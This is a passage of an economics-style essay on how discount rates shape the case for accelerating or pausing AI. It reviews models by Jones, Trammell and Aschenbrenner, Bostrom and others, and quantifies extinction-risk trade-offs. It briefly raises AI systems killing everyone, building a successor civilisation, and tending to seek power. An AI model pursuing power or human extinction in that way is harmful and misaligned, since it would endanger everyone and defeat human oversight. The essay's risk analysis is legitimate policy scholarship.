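A planner who responds to faster progress with stricter safety measures can raise that threshold. Once the planner is sacrificing consumption, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ−1), which is 5 in the example. This relies on safety measures that cover many experiments at once, such as testing wastewater for new diseases. Protective equipment doesn't, because it has to be bought for every laboratory. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore treat the higher threshold as specific to this model.

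When both kinds of danger are present, some intermediate speed minimises the total. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage from the 2025 version, which says that this speed may be finite but that "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive". A positive speed can still be slower than today's. Suppose that at today's speed, state risk contributes 4 points of total hazard and transition risk 1 point, with ζ = 2. At s times today's speed the total is 4/s + s, which is lowest at twice today's speed. If the two contributions are swapped, the best speed is half of today's.

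Below the risk-minimising speed, going faster makes people both richer and safer, so all planners would agree to speed up, whatever their ρ. They disagree only above that speed, where a patient planner would stay close to it and an impatient one would go faster to raise consumption.

### Speeding up AI alone

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result concerns a balanced acceleration, in which every technology that affects the hazard arrives sooner, including the protective ones. Their example shows how much this balance matters. In it, protection improves on a fixed schedule, dividing the hazard by (1 + t)² after t years, while dangerous technology grows as (1 + t)^k. If k is 0.5, the total hazard over all time is finite and humanity may survive. If speeding up only the dangerous technology raises k to 1.5, the total is infinite and extinction is certain.

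Faster AI without faster safety research resembles the second case more than a balanced acceleration, so the paper supports faster AI less than 2PM and Faster, please!'s *AI acceleration* suggest. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) adds that in one of Jones's earlier models, growth and safety compete for the same inventors, which makes growth less valuable than safety but not harmful.

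For AI alone, a longer wait lowers total risk if it removes more transition risk than it adds in state risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that AI probably carries the largest transition risk of any technology, so an extra year of delay might reduce total risk even if other dangerous technologies can't be held back. It rejects delays of hundreds or thousands of years because safety research would have diminishing returns and another dangerous technology, such as self-replicating nanotechnology, might arrive first. Once powerful AI is in use, a delay also adds state risk from the existing systems, as in Gan's model.

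### Whether the danger will end

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the hazard will fall as these models require. People who think extinction risk is high usually blame new technology, and future technology will be more powerful. They therefore need a reason to expect the present "time of perils" to be followed soon by lasting safety.

The value of reducing extinction risk now depends heavily on how soon the dangerous period ends. Suppose the risk is 20 percent a century during that period and 0.1 percent a century afterwards. If the period lasts two centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth as much as 16 centuries of life at today's level. If it lasts fifty centuries, the same cut is worth only a tenth of a century, because humanity will almost certainly die out before reaching safety anyway.

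Thorstad makes three objections to an earlier, 2020 version of Aschenbrenner's model. First, the hazard in that version came from consumption, whereas the dangers that worry most people, such as engineered diseases and AI, come from technology. Second, safety technology can itself be dangerous, since a device that deflects asteroids away from Earth could deflect one toward it. Third, governments underspend on safety because each country bears only part of the loss from extinction and elections reward quick results.

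Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model withstands the criticism. It answers the first objection, because technology now raises the hazard directly and survival is still possible. The second objection remains open because the model assumes that β exceeds α. This assumption guarantees that a rich enough society can buy safety, which is the point in dispute.

They concede much of the third point. They write that slowing down could be safer if policy is bad enough for long enough, and they cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that current policy falls far short even at a conventional discount rate. The planner in their model can be quite impatient but has to keep spending on safety as people get richer, and no government has committed to that.

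The formula h/(ρ + h) assumes that AI itself ends the time of perils, a possibility Thorstad leaves aside. A patient planner accepts a high risk from AI only if the danger would last for a very long time without AI and end soon with it. AI has less danger to remove if people would learn to manage dangerous technology without it, but if they wouldn't, it is harder to believe that a world with far more powerful technology would be safe.

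## Who argues for speed and who for a pause

In many arguments for speed or for a pause in AI development, the pure rate of time preference (ρ) is not the deciding factor. People who give later generations full weight are usually expected to favour a pause, and those who don't are expected to favour speed. Several well-known writers fit this pattern, but others give later generations full weight and favour speed, or are indifferent to them and favour caution.

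### The patient case for caution

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argued that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk ahead of speed, and he reduced their task to "Minimize existential risk!" He accepted that delay loses a vast number of potential lives. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support 10¹⁰ people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than 10¹³ potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a year's delay loses only a tiny share of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, 1 percent of it is ten million years. Bostrom therefore concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

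This exchange rate between delay and extinction risk depends heavily on the pure rate of time preference, ρ, but not on the number of lives, which multiplies the losses from delay and from extinction equally. If settlement brings constant welfare from then on, a delay of d years loses a share 1 − e^(−ρd) of the total, so avoiding one percentage point of extinction risk justifies a delay of about 0.01/ρ years. At the Stern Review's rate of 0.1 percent a year, that is ten years. For it to be ten million years, ρ would have to be about a ten-millionth of a percent.

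Bostrom says his conclusion could survive some discounting. The priority on safety does, since even at ρ = 0.1 percent a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by more than 0.1 percentage points. But welfare in distant galaxies would count for almost nothing. The supercluster is roughly 100 million light-years across, and at 0.1 percent, welfare only 100,000 years in the future has a weight of e^(−100), about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. A near-zero rate therefore supports very different arguments from a rate of exactly zero.

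The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord also argue for reducing existential risk. Shulman and Thornley, citing MacAskill, set out the best-known argument in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*: the expected future population is enormous, future lives will probably be good, and a future with more good lives is better. Ord's one-in-ten estimate of the risk from AI over a century combines a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2120 with a 20 percent chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives. For a planner deciding whether to adopt AI, the relevant figure is the 20 percent. Even at that risk, the argument supports a pause only if pausing would lower it.

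### Speed for people alive today

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, argues for speed because AI could bring medical advances, wealth and new products to billions of living people. Barnett gives no discount rate and says the argument doesn't come from impatience. Barnett sets the distant future aside because nobody can predict how a policy will affect it. Barnett would accept a year's delay to reduce the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay to reduce it by one point.

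Under the formula for Bostrom's trade-off, any ρ between 0.1 and 10.5 percent supports both of these judgments. If only living people count, ρ = 0 supports them too. About 62 million people die each year, so if AI would prevent all these deaths, a ten-year delay would mean about 620 million deaths. Barnett's estimate is nearly a billion. One percentage point of extinction risk means 82 million expected deaths, the same number as 16 months of delay.

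Unpredictability is a weaker reason to ignore extinction than to ignore other long-run effects, because a world without people is easy to predict. Barnett replies that an AI able to kill everyone would probably survive and could build its own civilisation. The people alive at the time would die, but the future would not be empty. If the AI civilisation is worth a fraction *a* of the human future it replaces, extinction destroys only 1 − *a* of the value, and the acceptable risk is 1/(1 − *a*) times as high. With *a* = 90 percent, Jones's planner with γ = 2 and ρ = 0.1 percent would accept a risk of 5 percent instead of 0.5 percent. If AI systems have no welfare, *a* is zero and the acceptable risk stays the same.

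Barnett also thinks that extinction is very unlikely and that delay would hardly reduce the risk, since planes, cars and anaesthesia became safer mainly through wide use. Someone who believes that delay adds no safety has no reason to wait, whatever the value of ρ.

In Bostrom's 2026 model, which also counts only existing people, an early launch is often optimal. Bostrom had already written in his 2003 paper that someone who cares only about existing people should emphasise speed, because those people need advanced technology to arrive before they die. Neither Bostrom nor Barnett relies on a high ρ. In Bostrom's model, a higher ρ delays the optimal launch when AI makes lives longer but no better.

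### The patient case for growth

The economist Tyler Cowen gives later generations full weight and concludes that we should grow faster. In *Caring about the Distant Future* (2007), he imagines astronauts who travel near the speed of light and return millions of years from now, having barely aged. At any positive discount rate, giving them enough fuel to land safely would be worth almost nothing today. Cowen thinks we plainly owe them the fuel, and that we owe the same concern to people born in the distant future.

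Cowen allows for impatience within a life, but he says that the rate between generations should be zero because nobody is "sitting around impatiently waiting to be born" (quoted by Kling in *Tyler Cowen's Philosophical Opus*). Jones's later model makes the same division between an individual and a social rate.

If we don't discount between generations, small differences in growth become very important. After 110 years, an extra percentage point of annual growth makes a society three times as rich as it would otherwise have been. Two extra points have the same effect in 55.5 years, and five in 22.5. Had the United States grown one point more slowly each year from 1870 to 1990, it would have been no richer than Mexico in 1990. Cowen therefore wants policy to maximise sustainable growth, subject to human rights. He ends his 2019 essay for Cato Unbound by calling for "economic growth, full steam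 ahead". According to 80,000 Hours, he starts from the premise that our top moral priority is to preserve and improve humanity's long-term future, which resembles Bostrom's position in 2003.

They differ about what threatens that future. Cowen mostly compares societies that survive but differ in wealth. When he discusses collapse, he treats the end of the world as terrible however far off it is, and he warns against growth that can't last, such as the Shah of Iran's forced modernisation. The principle of growth therefore doesn't determine how much extinction risk is worth taking for faster growth.

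Econlib's *How important is economic growth and can we do much about it* objects that Cowen sometimes moves from not discounting future welfare to not discounting future consumption. It suggests that doubling income in a rich country may raise welfare by only 1 or 2 percent. Tripling income would then raise welfare by about 1.6 to 3.2 percent, and a permanent gain of that size would justify an extinction risk of only 1.6 to 3.1 percent.

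Cowen's own forecast for AI further weakens the case for taking risks. In The Free Press' *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), he called AI "a truly major, transformational technological advance". But in a talk described in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he expected AI to raise growth only from about 2 to 2.5 percent a year because of human bottlenecks. With those growth rates and v = 6, Jones's model gives the following acceptable risks.

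| ρ, constant population | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.4% | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 16% | 0.13% |

A patient planner who shares Cowen's forecast should accept a considerable risk to get AI if utility has no ceiling, but almost none if γ is 2. Cowen can favour speed without contradicting himself if he thinks that the danger is small or that AI would also make people safer.

James Pethokoukis, who writes the newsletter Faster, please!, argues that AI would make people safer. Citing Trammell and Aschenbrenner, he compares progress to climbing a ladder with dangerous rungs, since a faster climber spends less time on each rung. He writes that if making AI safe takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of twenty reduces people's exposure to danger. This argument holds for state risk, which builds up over time, but not for transition risk, which comes from the steps themselves. Pethokoukis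 gives no discount rate. He also reports Jones's contrary finding that even infinite wealth might not justify risking extinction.

### The case for caution without future generations

Caring about later generations isn't necessary for caution either. In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that society will develop AI and asks how much it should spend on making it safer. The answer comes from a person who cares only about their own life. They choose what share s of income to spend on safety over ten years, after which AI may kill everyone. The best share satisfies

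s/(1 − s) = (effectiveness of spending) × (extinction risk) × (value of remaining life)

Effectiveness is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises 1 percent. The value of remaining life is measured in years of consumption, so a life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of US consumption per person. With a 1 percent risk and an effectiveness of only 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.8 percent.

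Jones's baseline assumes that spending is more effective at reducing risk. Spending can remove at most half of the 1 percent risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of the total risk. The baseline sets the curvature γ at 2 and the person's discount rate at about 1 percent a year.

| Case | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Extinction risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
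| Extinction risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| One later generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen values for the main inputs, still ignoring later generations. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 percent, and it was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. In about a third, the best choice was to spend nothing, mostly because the risk was very low or hard to reduce. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent.

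A discount rate of 1 percent isn't especially high, so these results show that people can favor caution without caring about later generations, but not that they would at a high ρ. In Jones's equations, raising the rate to 5 percent lowers the best share to spend on safety from 15.8 to 11.4 percent if a life is still worth $10 million. If the value of the remaining years of life is also recalculated at 5 percent, the share falls to about 6 percent, so even an impatient and selfish person would spend a lot on safety.

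Whether that person would also support a pause depends on what they would gain from AI. Suppose AI brings 10 percent growth instead of 2 percent, but not longer lives. A year's delay then leaves consumption about 8 percent lower in every later year. With γ = 2 and ρ = 1 percent, this loss equals 0.08/(0.01 + 0.1), or about 0.7 years of present consumption. Dividing by 180 shows that the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the extinction risk by at least 0.4 percentage points. If AI would instead cure ageing, as in Bostrom's model, the same delay has to lower the risk by about 2.4 points.

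Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion about spending using the US government's methods. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war imply a risk of about 1.85 percent per decade, which gives the average American about a 1 percent chance of dying in one in the next ten years. Shulman and Thornley propose a set of precautions costing less than $400 billion over a decade, and assume these would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

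That reduction would save an expected 181,500 American lives, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each, the lowest official value. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years and is discounted at 7 percent, it is worth $646 billion. Americans already alive would gain about 80 percent of the life-years saved, worth $517 billion. If only they count, the benefits exceed the cost of the precautions at any discount rate below about 10 percent. Including Americans not yet born raises that limit to about 12 percent. With a more typical value of life, a 3 percent discount rate and a 0.5-point fall in risk, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

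This is a strong case for spending on safety, but it has little bearing on whether to pause AI. Most of the money goes to pandemic protection, and no more than $10 billion goes to AI safety and governance. Shulman and Thornley also warn that very cautious regulation could deprive living people of technologies that would improve and lengthen their lives. They want governments to use ordinary cost-benefit analysis because the argument from future generations would justify extreme sacrifices that voters would reject. They think cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as policy based on that argument.

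### Häggström's reply to Bostrom

The mathematician Olle Häggström was dismayed by Bostrom's 2026 paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he makes three main objections. First, the analysis counts only people alive today. Second, it measures what they want almost entirely by the length and quality of their own lives, although many people also care about future generations. Third, it never mentions consent. Häggström thinks that at least "a solid majority of the world's population" should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

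None of these objections is about ρ. In Bostrom's basic model, a higher ρ delays the launch, so Häggström would have to argue for more impatience if he wanted to use ρ to justify a longer pause.

Häggström and Bostrom don't disagree much about the size of the risk either. Häggström notes that Bostrom still considers extinction from premature superintelligence plausible and substantially likely. Häggström does disagree with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, about how likely disaster is. In the same essay, he criticises Amodei for using his own experience of building AI to dismiss a theory that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek power.

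The main disagreement with Bostrom is over whose welfare counts. A planner who includes all later generations and doesn't discount their welfare would keep delaying AI for as long as research made it safer. Bostrom makes clear that his paper leaves out later generations, but Häggström replies that a researcher is responsible for which question he answers first. In the version of the paper he posted online, Bostrom says that the analysis for all generations "might never get done".

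Häggström and Bostrom also disagree about what living people want. Häggström predicts that the average person wouldn't accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He cites no survey, but if he is right, Bostrom's numbers are far off. Bostrom allows for people valuing extra decades less in a very long life, using a curvature of 0.26 from health economics. In a now-or-never choice between 40 and 1,400 more years, this lowers the acceptable risk only from 97 to 93 percent. To refuse a 1 percent risk on these grounds, a person would have to value the extra 1,360 years at about a hundredth of the first 40. A more likely reason for refusing is that people care about their children and humanity's survival as well as their own lifespan. Häggström says that Bostrom largely sets aside concern for others because it is mostly mutual among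 living people, but this reasoning doesn't cover concern for future people.

Imposing a gamble on people who refuse it may be wrong even if the odds are excellent, so adding up welfare can't settle the question of consent. But requiring consent doesn't automatically favour a pause, because old and sick people who would die during a long pause might not consent to it either. Häggström doesn't explain how a vote should treat them.

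### Ignoring future people is different from impatience

A planner who counts only living people and one with a high ρ both give the distant future little weight, so their views are easy to confuse. But a high ρ also reduces the value of later years in the lives of people already alive, while counting only living people does not.

The table shows how much weight each planner gives to later years. The first planner counts everyone, assumes a constant population, and discounts at ρ = 3 percent. The second counts only people alive today and has ρ = 0, so the weight on each year is the share of them still living under Bostrom's mortality assumptions.

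| Years from now | Everyone counts, ρ = 3% | Only living people count, ρ = 0, no AI | Only living people count, ρ = 0, successful AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22% | 29% | 97% |
| 100 | 5% | 8% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 49% |

Without AI, the two planners have similar time horizons. A successful AI extends the second planner's horizon by centuries because technology can reduce mortality. It leaves the first planner's horizon unchanged because ρ reflects the planner's values, which technology doesn't alter.

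This affects how they judge dangers far in the future. Suppose AI cured ageing but was certain to kill everyone in 200 years. Extinction at that date would destroy 0.2 percent of the future's value for the first planner and 87 percent for the second, since most of today's people would still be alive with centuries ahead of them. The second planner would also accept a higher immediate risk of extinction in exchange for longer lives, up to 97 percent for Bostrom's cure, compared with 44 percent for the first (with a fixed number of births).

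The two assumptions can also be combined, as in Jones's spending model.

### A planner unsure which rate is right

A planner who finds both the ethical and the market-based arguments about ρ partly convincing could average over the possible discount rates. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1998 that doing so doesn't give the average rate. Cowen explains the result with an example from the judge Richard Posner, in which the right rate is equally likely to be 1 or 5 percent.

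| Years from now | Weight at 1% | Weight at 5% | Average weight | Effective yearly rate at that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 61% | 76% | 2.6% |
| 30 | 74% | 22% | 48% | 1.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.7% | 19% | 1.1% |
| 300 | 5% | 0.00003% | 2.5% | 1.0% |

If discount factors based on rates of 1 percent and 5 percent are averaged with equal weight, the effective rate starts at 3 percent and falls toward 1 percent. After 100 years, almost nothing has value at the 5 percent rate, so nearly all of the average comes from the 1 percent rate. Weitzman applied the same reasoning to disagreement among experts. Cowen accepts the logic but thinks it doesn't go far enough, because any positive long-run rate still makes one life today worth more than the survival of the world at some distant date.

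Averaging the weights is the same as averaging the welfare totals. A constant stream of future welfare is worth about 30 times as much at ρ = 0.1 percent as at 3 percent, so the patient view dominates the average even when the planner thinks it is probably wrong.

The waiting example, with k = 0.2 and a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, shows how strong this effect is. One could instead multiply each view's total by its ρ, so that a constant future is worth 1 on both views.

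| Probability that ρ is 0.1% rather than 3% | Best wait, averaging raw totals | Best wait, averaging normalised totals |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 months | 10 months |
| 10% | 15 years | 1.6 years |
| 50% | 29 years | 7 years |
| 100% | 32 years | 32 years |

With raw totals, a 10 percent chance that the patient view is right lengthens the wait from months to 15 years. If the patient view has ρ = 0, its total is infinite, and the planner waits forever if that view has any chance of being right. With normalised totals, the best wait at even odds rises only from 7.1 to 7.6 years as the lower rate approaches zero. Weitzman's result still holds, but it takes effect later. If rates of 3 and 0.1 percent are equally likely, the lower rate has the greater weight from the start with raw totals, but only after 117 years with normalised ones.

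The weakness of normalising is that it creates a disagreement about the present. Before normalising, both views count a year of welfare today as one year. Afterwards, that year makes up 3 percent of all value on the impatient view and 0.1 percent on the patient one, so the impatient view has 30 times as much influence over anything that affects only the present.

Other ways of normalising also have problems. For example, the planner could treat the gap between the best and worst available options as equally important on both views. At even odds, the best wait is then 6 years if the planner can wait any length of time or never adopt AI. If a law rules out waits longer than ten years, the best wait falls to 4.4 years, even though a 6-year wait is still allowed.
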